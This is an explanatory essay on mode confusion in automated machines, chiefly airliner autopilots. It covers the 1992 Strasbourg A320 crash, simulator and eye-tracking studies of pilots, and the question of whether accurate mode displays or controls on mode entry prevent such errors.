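# Mode confusion and whether accurate status displays prevent it

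## What mode confusion is and what a status display can do about it

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a machine is in, or about what the machine will do in that mode. A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does on its own and how it responds to input. In a text editor with separate modes for writing and commands, the same keystrokes can either add a word or act on the whole document. Accidents involving highly automated airliners made mode confusion a safety concern in the 1990s. It also occurs in nuclear control rooms, on ordinary computers and with AI coding agents, which write and run code and have permission modes that determine what they may do without asking the user. Designers usually respond with a status display, which is any light, text or symbol that shows the active mode or state. The open question is whether a correct display is enough to prevent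 mode confusion, or whether something must also control entry into the mode.

The idea of mode confusion began with simple devices. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 everyday mistakes, about 200 of them from his own collection, and identified a kind he called mode errors, in which an action would be right in the mode the person assumes but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. More of his examples came from computer users than from anyone else. In one experimental text editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the means of recovering it. Norman pointed out that people who make such errors form a sensible intention and carry it out properly, but have misread the situation. The action itself may not feel wrong, so they often discover the mistake only from its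 result.

A car's cruise control can surprise a driver in the same way. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe what happened to Degani on a highway one rainy night. He set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, which overrides the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that he had set it. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, meaning to coast towards a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, where luckily there was no other traffic.

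Andre and Degani then worked out that even a driver who fully understood the system could not have predicted from the controls whether the car would keep slowing or return to 40, unless he remembered setting a speed. The car had no indicator for an engaged cruise control, and its switches looked the same whether he had only turned the system on or had also set a speed and was overriding it. A correct indicator would have shown him which was the case.

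### What automation adds

In that system, the return to 40 was the only mode change the car made without a command at that moment. Such changes are routine on an automated aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, extended Norman's idea from devices that wait for input to automation that a person supervises. Their main case was the flight management system, a computer that pilots can program to fly an aircraft from takeoff to landing. It changes mode when a pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to keep a pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration.

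On an older device, a user had to do something to commit a mode error and usually saw the result soon. A pilot supervising a flight management system can also err by failing to intervene when a mode change requires it, and the effects of a wrong mode may stay hidden for a long time. Supervision therefore requires mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active, what it does and what will change it.

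Sarter and Woods took an example from the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle, the automation holds the chosen speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch, and altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply. Pilots could enter it by pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, by pulling the speed knob while in another mode called EXPEDITE, or by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was closing in on the previous one. Sarter and Woods believe the pilot entered it the third way, without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target and that selecting a new altitude would therefore change the mode. Because he expected no change, he may not have watched the mode labels closely. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover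 with the engines at idle.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, used to list the three questions that pilots of such aircraft ask most often: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a question about entry, and it became the title of the journal version of their paper, Sarter and Woods (1995), *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

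### What the name of a mode leaves open

In *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, written for NASA's Ames Research Center, Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995) traced mode problems to three sources. People misidentify the current mode, do not understand how the machine behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next mode change will bring. A label that names the current mode directly addresses only misidentification. If Degani's car had had a lamp marked "cruise engaged", he would have known the mode, but he would still have had to know that the gas pedal suspends the cruise control without cancelling it, and to remember that it would resume at 40.

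Experienced professionals can lack this kind of knowledge. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission in which the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, failed during the final approach. About half did not know how the loss would affect the automation's behaviour and could not explain it afterwards.

*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) retells an incident in which the captain of an MD-88 airliner wrongly predicted what the autopilot would do. He had set it to level off at 5,000 feet, but an adjustment to the vertical speed disarmed that instruction without his knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past that altitude. The name of the current climb mode does not show whether the climb will stop.

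Status displays are even harder to read in large systems, because each subsystem has its own mode and the whole has no single one. Degani and colleagues describe the status of such a system as a vector of all the active modes. Someone who reads every label correctly must still work out what the combination does. Designers can show more than mode names, such as the stored speed, or the next mode change and what will trigger it. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, a literature review by Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, found that existing mode displays were often simple and sometimes outdated, but difficult to expand without overloading the user. The reviewers thought predictive approaches were promising.

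Bredereke and Lankenau, at the University of Bremen, gave mode confusion a mathematical definition that helps to place the display among its possible remedies. They describe a machine by its traces, the sequences of events it can go through, and by its failures. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the machine may refuse once s has happened. Let P be the machine's behaviour as the person perceives it, and S the behaviour the person expects to perceive. The two fit together when

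traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

On this definition, mode confusion occurs when the machine does something the person has ruled out, or fails to do something the person is counting on, and the behaviour matters to safety. This can happen because the person has wrong knowledge of the machine, drops something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand, misses or misperceives an event, or makes a slip of memory or reasoning. A status display can help with missed events and memory lapses, but it does much less for someone who misunderstands how the machine works.

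### From signal to action

A status display prevents a mode error only if it is correct and the person looks at it, understands it, compares it with what they intended, and acts in time.

Whether a status signal is correct depends on which state it is meant to show. A machine has a commanded state, which is the state it was told to be in, and an actual state. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) explains that control depends on monitoring both, because a controller compares the desired state with the actual one and corrects any mismatch. A light wired to the command can show only the commanded state, as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island did in 1979. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had a related problem. They entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond.

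A correct signal has no effect on a person who does not notice it. Norman describes a flight on which fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by slowly turning the control wheel to the right. The wheel was in plain view, but the pilots noticed its position only after the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. Such stories are suggestive at best, and recordings of airline pilots' eye movements are a more direct test.

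Comparison with intention is a separate step that is easy to overlook. In his earlier paper, Norman wrote that a slip can be caught only if some monitoring process compares what the person expected with what occurred, and the two differ. A driver who glances at "cruise engaged" while holding a steady 60 sees nothing that conflicts with what he wants at that moment, and the conflict arises only miles later, on the ramp.

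Even an attentive user can notice mode confusion too late, as a toy machine in Bredereke and Lankenau's paper shows. The machine accepts two inputs, a and b, and the user's mental model of it lacks one of its modes. If the user enters a, a, a, a, the machine produces x, y, z, x, as the user expects. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the machine produces x, y, z, z, but the user expects x, y, z, x. The machine and the mental model diverge at the second input, but the outputs don't differ until the fourth, so a user who watches only the outputs has no evidence of a problem in between. A mode display could reveal the divergence immediately, which is a strong argument for having one, provided that somebody looks at it before the fourth input.

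Suppose each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then succeed about 77% of the time, and making the signal perfect would raise that only to 81%. Real steps are hardly independent, since a heavy workload makes most of them harder at once.

### Controlling the way in

A mode-entry control is any condition that someone or something must meet before a mode becomes active, such as a check, a confirmation, a guarded switch or a second person's agreement. Because it acts before the mode changes, its protection does not depend on later monitoring, whereas a display shows a mode that is already active and stays active until somebody notices and intervenes. An entry control may also need attention, since a confirmation does little good if the person agrees without reading it, but it needs that attention at one known moment, and the machine does not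 enter the new mode in the meantime.

Sarter and Woods had doubts about controls of this kind. A forcing function, a term they take from Lewis and Norman, stops an action from continuing until the user has corrected the problem. It works if each intention has only one legitimate action, or if the system can infer what the user is trying to do. Otherwise the system would have to query almost any action and would interrupt people at the wrong times. They also considered "management by consent", under which every member of the team, human and machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They argued that making everybody check everything seems counterproductive if the purpose of automation is to lighten the work.

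How much an entry control could help depends on whether the person chose the mode. Degani set his cruise control on purpose, so asking him to confirm it would have changed nothing. He needed a reminder ten miles later, or a car that did not resume 40 without a new command. According to Sarter and Woods, the Bangalore pilot never chose OPEN DESCENT. A request to confirm the change would have reached him before the engines went to idle.

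Norman's 1989 paper makes the best case that better displays are enough. He blamed the accidents he studied on poor feedback rather than on automation itself. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a slow loss of engine power until it reached its limits, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman argued that a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the captain would have looked into it. For mode errors, his 1983 design rules call for better feedback, as O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises them. On this view, a label that nobody notices is a bad display, and it tells us little about what good ones could do. Displays can also cover modes that a person entered deliberately and then forgot, as well as automatic changes that nobody could stop to approve,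 and they cause no delay when a crew needs a mode at once.

Norman conceded, however, that the feedback in his cases was potentially available but people had not attended to it properly, and that designers did not yet know how to present it well. Defenders of displays risk counting every failure as proof that the display was not good enough.

The argument for also controlling entry into modes starts from those concessions. Mode changes cluster in the busiest phases of a flight, when pilots have the least attention to spare, and some errors do damage before anyone can respond. DePaul University's *Modes* quotes a definition by the interface designer Jef Raskin that supports this argument. It says an interface is modal with respect to a gesture if the gesture can produce different responses depending on the system's state and that state is not the user's locus of attention. If the user is absorbed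 in the work, the interface remains modal even with an indicator at the edge of the screen. Supporters of controlling entry can keep displays, but they have to accept interruptions and delay, and explain what should happen when a machine must change mode immediately to protect the people who depend on it.

An accident or experiment bears on this dispute only if we can establish separately whether the display was correct, whether anyone looked at it, whether they understood it, and how the machine entered the mode. A crash with a false indicator is not evidence against accurate ones. Errors made with a correct display that was easy to notice and understand would be strong evidence against relying on displays alone. They would also favour entry control if nobody had meant to enter the mode.

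## Strasbourg, 1992: one number with two meanings

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain in darkness and cloud while descending towards Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The autopilot had been taking the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute, more than three times the rate the approach called for. The captain had probably set "33" on the autopilot's control panel, which could mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees or a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, depending on the mode.

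A French commission investigated the accident for 22 months and published its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The commission could reconstruct what the aircraft did almost second by second but never determined what the pilots believed they had told the autopilot to do.

### One knob for two modes

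An A320 pilot could give the autopilot a descent target as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode, or as a slope, in flight path angle mode. Airbus paired vertical speed mode with steering by compass heading, and flight path angle mode with steering by track over the ground. Pilots switched between the two pairs with a push-button in the middle of the flight control unit, the panel under the windscreen where they set the autopilot's targets. A single knob further to the right set the descent target, and pulling it started the descent.

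One click of the knob changed the target by 0.1 degrees in flight path angle mode and by 100 feet per minute in vertical speed mode, so 33 clicks from zero set either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. The same small window showed the target in either mode, with vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. The digits were three times as large as the letters that named the mode.

The commission put the aircraft's ground speed at the start of the descent at about 170 knots, or nautical miles per hour. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, so the two targets compare as follows:

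- Speed over the ground: 170 × 6,076 ÷ 60 ≈ 17,215 feet per minute
- A 3.3 degree path as a rate: 17,215 × tan 3.3° ≈ 990 feet per minute
- 3,300 feet per minute as an angle: arctan(3,300 ÷ 17,215) ≈ 10.9 degrees

The second angle agrees with the commission's estimate of about 11 degrees at impact. The descent began at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet. A 3.3 degree path between those heights would have taken nearly seven nautical miles and almost two and a half minutes. At a steady 3,300 feet per minute, the same descent would take two miles and 43 seconds. The actual descent lasted 58 seconds because the rate took time to build up. The commission gave the correct vertical speed as about 800 feet per minute, which fits a 3.3 degree path at a slower 137 knots.

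### How the aircraft came to be in vertical speed mode

The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61 hours on the type. They had planned a different approach and changed it when the controller warned of a delay. The new one had no radio beam to guide the aircraft down, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. While briefing it, the captain converted the 5.5% slope on the chart into 3.3 degrees. (Strictly it is 3.15 degrees, a harmless difference.)

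The controller then gave the crew a series of headings to bring the aircraft round. The captain flew them in heading mode, which was paired with vertical speed mode for any descent. Air Inter's procedures called for switching to the other pair before the final turn, and the commission thought he might have delayed this to make the headings easier to follow. The turn was too tight. When the aircraft reached the point where it was due to descend, both pilots were busy getting back on course for the runway.

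If the captain forgot to switch modes, nobody chose vertical speed mode for the descent; it was left over from the turn and took effect when he pulled the knob. At San Francisco in 2013 and Houston in 2019, by contrast, a pilot's action selected a mode the crew did not want.

The flight recorders did not store which pair was active, so the commission inferred it from the aircraft's movements. Switching pairs during a manoeuvre would have jolted the control surfaces, and the recordings showed no such jolt after the final turn began. The investigators then simulated the descent in both modes. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent about 200 feet per minute slower than the recorded one. The autopilot also began to ease the nose back up at a predictable margin before reaching its target. In the simulation, this happened at 2,250 feet per minute in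 vertical speed mode and at 1,965 in flight path angle mode. The recording showed about 2,250, so the mode was almost certainly vertical speed.

### What the captain may have believed

The commission considered two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the captain believed flight path angle mode was active and meant to set 3.3 degrees. He had either forgotten to switch modes or pressed the wrong button, since an identical one beside the knob changed the altitude units. In the second, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but set "33" because it was the number from his briefing, without thinking about its units.

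The first explanation is a plain case of mode confusion. The second is harder to classify, because the captain's mistake was in the number, and a label reading "vertical speed" would have matched what he believed.

The commission called a third explanation, an equipment fault, not very probable. If the mode button had failed, the displays would still have shown the true mode, but if the panel had corrupted the number on its way to the autopilot, the window would have shown the correct target while the aircraft followed a different one. Investigators knew of one control unit with that kind of fault, found eight months after the accident, in about 1.4 million flying hours across the A320 fleet. The displays at Strasbourg were therefore probably correct.

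The commission thought it highly improbable that the crew had chosen the steep descent on purpose. The voice recording contains no mention of such a plan, and the pilots knew there was high ground beneath them.

### Correct displays that did not correct the crew

If the equipment was working, the crew had the following evidence in front of them.

| Display | What it showed | What limited its use |
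|---|---|---|
| Window on the flight control unit | "33", with small letters for vertical speed | Pilots could read the letters only from directly in front |
| Flight mode annunciator, the strip of mode labels on each pilot's main display | The vertical speed label, boxed for ten seconds | Pilots could read it only by looking almost straight at it |
| Vertical speed indicator | A needle at the end of its scale and two digits, in amber | The scale stopped at 2,000 feet per minute |
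| Flight director, which gives steering guidance | Centred crossed bars | Centred bars indicate that the aircraft is following its target, whatever the target is |
| Pitch and altitude | The nose more than 5 degrees down and altitude falling quickly | The pilots had to compare both with what they expected |
| Navigation display | The aircraft's position on the approach | It contained no vertical profile |

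The crossed bars were also a clue to the mode, because flight path angle mode used a different symbol. The commission doubted that pilots so new to the aircraft would make the connection automatically.

Air Inter taught its pilots to check anything they set on the control unit against their main display. That display showed the mode and the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected descent target.

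With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes because the airspeed was rising, so he had looked at the screen that also showed the amber vertical speed indicator. He dealt with the speed without questioning its cause. Twelve seconds later he remarked, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", but the commission could not tell what prompted this. By then the aircraft was about 500 feet too low. Neither pilot had called out the height check due at nine nautical miles from the radio beacon.

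The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when a plane is dangerously close to terrain. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against installing one after trials in the 1970s produced alarms at the wrong moments.

The commission thought the vertical displays were adequate for a crew who knew what flight path they were following, but could not adequately warn a crew who were mistaken about it. It could not show that the layout had caused the accident. But it thought the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed, according to the conclusions reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*.

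Certification had not exposed the problem. The rules required a display of the active mode, and the position of a button did not count as one. Observers on 50 test flights recorded 81 crew errors and took none of them as a sign that the mode displays were misleading. However, the Ministry of Transport and Tourism commission could not establish for certain which modes the test crews had used. The commission estimated that crews in service made such mode errors, and failed to notice them for some time, about once in every 100,000 flying hours.

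### Twelve pilots and a wrong mode

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes two similar incidents that ended safely. In July 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick intended a three degree descent, but the aircraft descended far below its path. The crew climbed away when the ground proximity warning sounded. In June 1990, a crew approaching San Diego made the same error and recognised it after about ten seconds.

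The two researchers recreated the error in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with twelve airline pilots, who averaged 9,800 flying hours. They told the pilots that the experiment was a test of a head-up display, a transparent screen at eye level, for landings in poor visibility. The pilots were to have the autopilot follow a set descent angle, then fly by hand once they saw the runway. They called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter acting as co-pilot entered them.

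The aircraft flew the first three approaches as requested. On the fourth, the experimenter selected vertical speed mode, and the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees. The main display and the control unit both showed the mode correctly. The head-up display did not show the mode, but it showed the vertical speed in full, as -3200.

One pilot noticed the steep descent immediately and asked for the mode to be corrected. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six acted only after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were some 500 feet above the ground, and four hit the ground without acting. The paper gives heights rather than detection times, but at a steady 3,200 feet per minute, losing 1,500 feet takes about 28 seconds and losing 2,800 feet takes about 53. The real delays would have been somewhat longer, because the descent rate had to build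 up first.

Eleven of the twelve pilots therefore deviated significantly from the intended path, as the paper's conclusions state. Its abstract gives the number as ten, apparently leaving out the pilot who recovered after 1,500 feet.

All of the pilots commented on the high rate of descent while it was happening, so they had evidence that something was wrong. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, much as the Strasbourg captain used his airbrakes. Many hesitated because they were confused or thought the descent angle they had requested might require such a rate. The pilot who reacted immediately was the only one to identify the wrong mode before the run ended. Two others noticed the mode labels only after they had taken over.

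This is good evidence that a correct label can fail even with pilots who are already worried, but we can't infer from it how often one would fail with a trained A320 crew. None of the twelve pilots had flown the A320 or used a head-up display, the instructions drew their attention away from the panel, and the co-pilot was the source of the error. The emphasis on the head-up display also reflected an early theory about Strasbourg, but the French commission concluded that the captain most probably had not used his. The researchers also didn't record where the pilots looked, as later eye-tracking studies did.

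In the original study, each pilot encountered one wrong selection, made by a person acting as co-pilot, and none cross-checked it. Later accounts have changed this important detail. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, repeats a summary in which 11 of 12 pilots deviated after "uncommanded" mode changes with normal annunciation, which suggests that the automation changed mode by itself.

### Four digits instead of two

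Johnson and Pritchett cite a trade report that, by January 1994, a retrofit made the control unit display vertical speed as four digits. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute would then appear as "3300", which pilots are unlikely to mistake for 3.3 degrees. Flight International also noted that the autopilot interface had changed since the crash when it reported acquittals in the criminal case.

The new format addresses both explanations that the commission considered quite probable, since in each the captain had 3.3 in mind. It would be especially useful if he knew the mode but set the wrong number, because a clearer mode label would not have helped him in that case.

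The four-digit format works only if a pilot looks at the window after setting the target. The Strasbourg crew were watching their lateral position, and the simulator pilots mostly monitored the aircraft's speed, height and descent rate rather than the control unit. A four-digit target would have been a better clue than the -3200 on their head-up display, because no descent angle has four digits, but it would have appeared on a panel they were not checking. The change also left the main display without the selected descent target. Three of the twelve pilots had asked for physically separate selectors for the two modes, which a new number format does not provide.

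A wrong selection that nobody checks needs a different remedy. Air Inter already required pilots to announce mode changes aloud, but the Strasbourg recording contains no such call-out at the start of the descent. One of the simulator pilots proposed that the pilot flying call out both the mode and the target, and that the other pilot respond. If the second pilot read the actual settings before responding, this could catch either a forgotten mode change or a wrong number.

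The aircraft could also have checked the selection. The A320's vertical speed indicator turned amber when the aircraft was descending too fast near the ground, which at Strasbourg happened about 20 seconds into the descent. A similar check when the captain pulled the knob could have required him to confirm 3,300 feet per minute while the aircraft was still level at 5,000 feet. Crews who needed a fast descent would have had to answer one more prompt.

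## What airline pilots do with a correct mode display

The captain at Strasbourg was new to the A320, and none of the twelve pilots who later faced the same error in a simulator had flown one. Inexperience with the aircraft might therefore explain their mistakes better than the mode display does. Other researchers have tested airline pilots on aircraft types they flew professionally, and several recorded where the pilots looked.

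### What pilots know about the labels

The simulator study in which Sarter and Woods made the glideslope signal fail mainly tested pilots' knowledge. Of the 20 pilots, 14 had considerable experience of the Boeing 737-300 and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor as second pilot, and answered questions about the automation during quiet stretches.

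Some questions were about the takeoff roll. The annunciator first shows "N1", which means the autothrottle, which sets engine power, is driving the engines to takeoff thrust. At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD", and the pilot can then move the throttles by hand. Only five pilots expected both labels, while twelve named one and three named neither. Only one pilot predicted the whole sequence of mode labels for the takeoff.

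The difference between the two labels matters if a crew has to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. The autothrottle still controls the throttles at that speed, so it will push them forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. When the researchers asked twenty pilots how they would stop the aircraft, four included disconnecting the autothrottle, and one of the four thought it was merely standard procedure. The other sixteen described pulling back the throttles, reversing the engines and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them realised their omission when asked directly about it.

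None of the pilots flew the aborted takeoff. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand "just in case", which might have worked. The pilots' answers therefore show what they knew about a mode, but not how many would have lost control of the engine power.

Experience helped with routine work. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. Experience made much less difference to rare events such as the aborted takeoff, which pilots seldom get to practise in airline flying. Some pilots had been unaware of a gap in their knowledge, including one who told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this."

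When the glideslope signal failed, the glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise this, although they appeared to be looking straight at the display. The researchers had no eye tracker and did not time the delays, so they could not establish what those pilots had seen.

### Where twenty 747 pilots looked

Sarter studied the question again with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens in an experiment published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation Mumaw gave while working at Boeing, describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used real airline checklists, and an experimenter sat in the second pilot's seat. The researchers tracked the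 pilots' eyes, recorded how they handled planned events, and tested their understanding of the automation afterwards.

The pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main display but only about 2.5% looking at the annunciator within it, according to a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024). Their glances at the annunciator lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen.

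Over an hour, 2.5% comes to 90 seconds, or about 225 glances at 0.40 seconds each. That is one glance every 16 seconds on average, so the pilots kept checking the annunciator but spent little time looking at it. An earlier study in an Airbus A340 simulator, with only four crews, produced a similar figure of 4.7% for the pilot flying.

The experimenters also inserted three false labels, one during the climb and two during the descent. Each named a mode that would not normally appear at that point in the flight. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false label, for a total of at least 30 occasions. A pilot noticed that the label was inappropriate on only one of those occasions, early in the descent.

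This result does not show whether pilots would use a correct label to fix a real problem. The experimenters changed the label without changing what the aircraft did, so the display was wrong. A pilot who ignored it and watched the speed and altitude understood what the aircraft was doing better than one who believed it. The experiment tested whether pilots would notice a label that made no sense in context, and almost none did.

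### A true label that nine pilots saw and left alone

Another event on the same flight did test this. The pilots received a revised cruise altitude, and when they entered it in the flight management system, the automation switched to VNAV ALT mode. The annunciator showed this correctly. VNAV stands for vertical navigation, a family of modes that normally follow the altitudes in the programmed flight plan. In VNAV PTH mode, the aircraft starts down by itself at the planned point, but in VNAV ALT it stays at its cruise altitude until the pilot takes further action.

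*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) reports that four of 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but took no action. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

Those nine pilots had looked at a correct display. Mumaw and Billman consider two explanations possible. The pilots may not have registered which VNAV mode they were in, or they may have read the label correctly without knowing that it ruled out an automatic descent.

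In one study that Sarter reviews, researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots and asked which mode was engaged. The pilots could usually recall that some mode was engaged but not which one, and they did worst on the VNAV modes. Boeing found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every VNAV mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan, according to a 2004 paper quoted by Rosenkrans. A pilot who believed this could read "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expect the aircraft to descend on time.

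A more conspicuous label might have drawn the attention of the seven pilots who neither looked at it nor corrected the mode. If the four who restored the right mode all looked at the label first, then 13 pilots looked and 31% of them corrected the mode. At that rate, about two of the other seven would have corrected it had they looked, for a total of six out of 20. The numbers are small, but even under this assumption, which favors the display, most of the failures would have remained.

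Entering an altitude put the aircraft in VNAV ALT, a mode the pilots had not asked for. A prompt at entry could have stopped them and asked whether they accepted the change, but if it only named the new mode, they would have needed the same knowledge to understand it as to understand the mode label. The prompt would have needed to state that the aircraft would no longer begin its descent by itself. A display could also state this, but it would only help a pilot who looked at it before the descent was due.

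### Mode changes that pilots did not check

The cruise event was one of many mode changes. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker counted all of them in an experiment published in 2006. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a moving simulator with Boeing 737 displays, while the researchers tracked the eyes of both the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. At the end, the researchers made the glideslope capture fail, which forced the crews to break off the landing.

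The twelve flights contained 418 mode changes, of which pilots caused 247 and the automation 171. That is about 35 an hour, or one every 100 seconds or so. Sarter gives the following results for how soon pilots looked at the annunciator after a change:

| First look at the annunciator | Share of mode changes |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 47% |
| Between 10 and 20 seconds | 13% |
| Never | About 40% |

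The researchers found no significant difference between how often pilots checked a mode they had just selected and how often they checked one the automation had changed on its own. Pilots often left their own selections unconfirmed, so they could easily have missed a wrong button press or a forgotten setting.

The pilot flying checked 56% of the changes and missed 44%, while the monitoring pilot checked 65% and missed 35%. These miss rates average close to 40%, which suggests that the overall result counts each pilot separately. A second pilot therefore gives some protection. If the two missed changes independently, both would have missed about 15% of them, or roughly five an hour. Both could have missed as many as 35% if they tended to be busy at the same moments.

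Many airlines try to close this gap by requiring a pilot to call out each mode change. Rosenkrans notes that the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, recommends the practice in its training material on approaches and landings. A call-out makes one pilot put the mode into words and gives the other a chance to object.

A call-out checks the aircraft's mode only if the pilot reads the label before speaking. If the pilot flying makes all the call-outs and never looks at the annunciator after 44% of mode changes, then at most 56% of changes can be called out from the display. Among the rest, an automatic change that nobody has seen will probably go unannounced. After a change the pilot commanded, the pilot may announce the mode they meant to select rather than the one that is active, and the other pilot then hears a confident but false call-out.

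One of the twelve pilots in the Strasbourg experiment proposed a spoken response, which would reduce this risk if the second pilot read the label first. The Air Transport Association, which represents US airlines, recommended that pilots deliberately scan the mode labels even when they have not selected anything, because so many mode changes happen without pilot input.

Pilots can also fail to respond to a correct spoken call-out. Sarter describes a 2013 study by France's accident investigation bureau on aborted landings. One pilot in the study was so absorbed in setting targets on the control panel that he did not notice the aircraft climbing well past its target of 2,500 feet. His co-pilot told him they were passing 3,000 feet, and he still did not react, even though an altitude is easier to grasp than a mode label.

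### An automatic change close to the ground

Delays of 10 or 20 seconds may be harmless in cruise. *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data*, by Dill, Young and colleagues, examined their possible effects near the ground. Eleven airline crews flew approaches in a NASA simulator modelled on the Boeing 787. In one scenario, based on the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines aircraft, the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed at about 1,600 feet. The failure caused the automation to behave as though the aircraft were landing. The throttles went to idle and the aircraft began to follow the runway's centreline.

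The annunciator correctly showed the new modes, "IDLE" and "ROLLOUT FLARE". The only other sign of the fault was a small height reading on the same screen. Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at the annunciator within five seconds, but on five of the flights the monitoring pilot took more than 18 seconds.

In an earlier experiment in the same simulator, monitoring pilots looked at the annunciator every 4.1 seconds on average, and those flying the aircraft looked every 9.5 seconds. These averages can hide long gaps when other work draws a pilot's attention away.

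Two of the crews show how much it can matter when and for how long pilots look at the annunciator. In one crew, the monitoring pilot looked after two seconds and kept looking for 11, and the pilot flying later looked for 10. They kept the aircraft's pitch comparatively steady. In the other, the pilot flying glanced at the annunciator, but the monitoring pilot did not look for about 35 seconds. Neither mentioned the mode change, and the pitch varied widely as the pilot flying fought the automation.

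Every crew eventually disconnected the automation, which was the right response, but several took 30 to 60 seconds to do it, even though the display correctly named a dangerous mode that nobody had selected. Some pilots asked each other what had just happened or why the aircraft was behaving as it was. None of the 22 pilots had experienced this failure before, which may explain part of the delay. A confirmation prompt would have been a poor remedy because the crew would have had to answer it at low altitude in the middle of a failure. Such aircraft usually carry two radar altimeters, and the automation could have compared them before it began to land, without any action from the pilots.

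### Making a mode change harder to miss

Regulators tried to improve the annunciator. In 2006 the United States adopted new standards for flight guidance systems, the first change to that rule since 1964, and harmonised them with Europe's. According to Rosenkrans, the FAA's guidance on the rule advises that the display draw attention to a waiting mode when it becomes active, for instance by boxing or flashing the label for about ten seconds. The guidance also suggests sounds for some situations, such as when an autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct.

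Boeing already highlighted mode changes with a temporary green box, and its researchers had reported in 2004 that 30 to 40% of these changes went undetected. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had also displayed a box around its new mode label for ten seconds. The regulators were therefore recommending a feature whose limits were partly known. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing's figure without saying how many pilots were studied or how the researchers measured detection, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. There is also no comparable figure for the same changes without the box, and the box may well have helped.

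A brief highlight might disappear before pilots look at it. In the 2006 experiment, pilots first looked at the annunciator between 10 and 20 seconds after 13% of the mode changes, by which time a ten-second box would have disappeared. A box that stayed until a pilot acknowledged it would solve this, but with 35 mode changes an hour, pilots might soon acknowledge boxes without reading them.

The new standards also called for manufacturers to consider how pilots had ended up in the wrong mode in the past, such as by confusing two similar knobs or bumping a switch that moved too easily. A DC-9 captain reported a case of the second error in 2007. His first officer was cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. The crew noticed only when an altitude alert sounded 250 feet higher. A stiffer or guarded switch could have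 prevented the mode change, whereas a better label would have had to catch the attention of two pilots who had no reason to expect a change.

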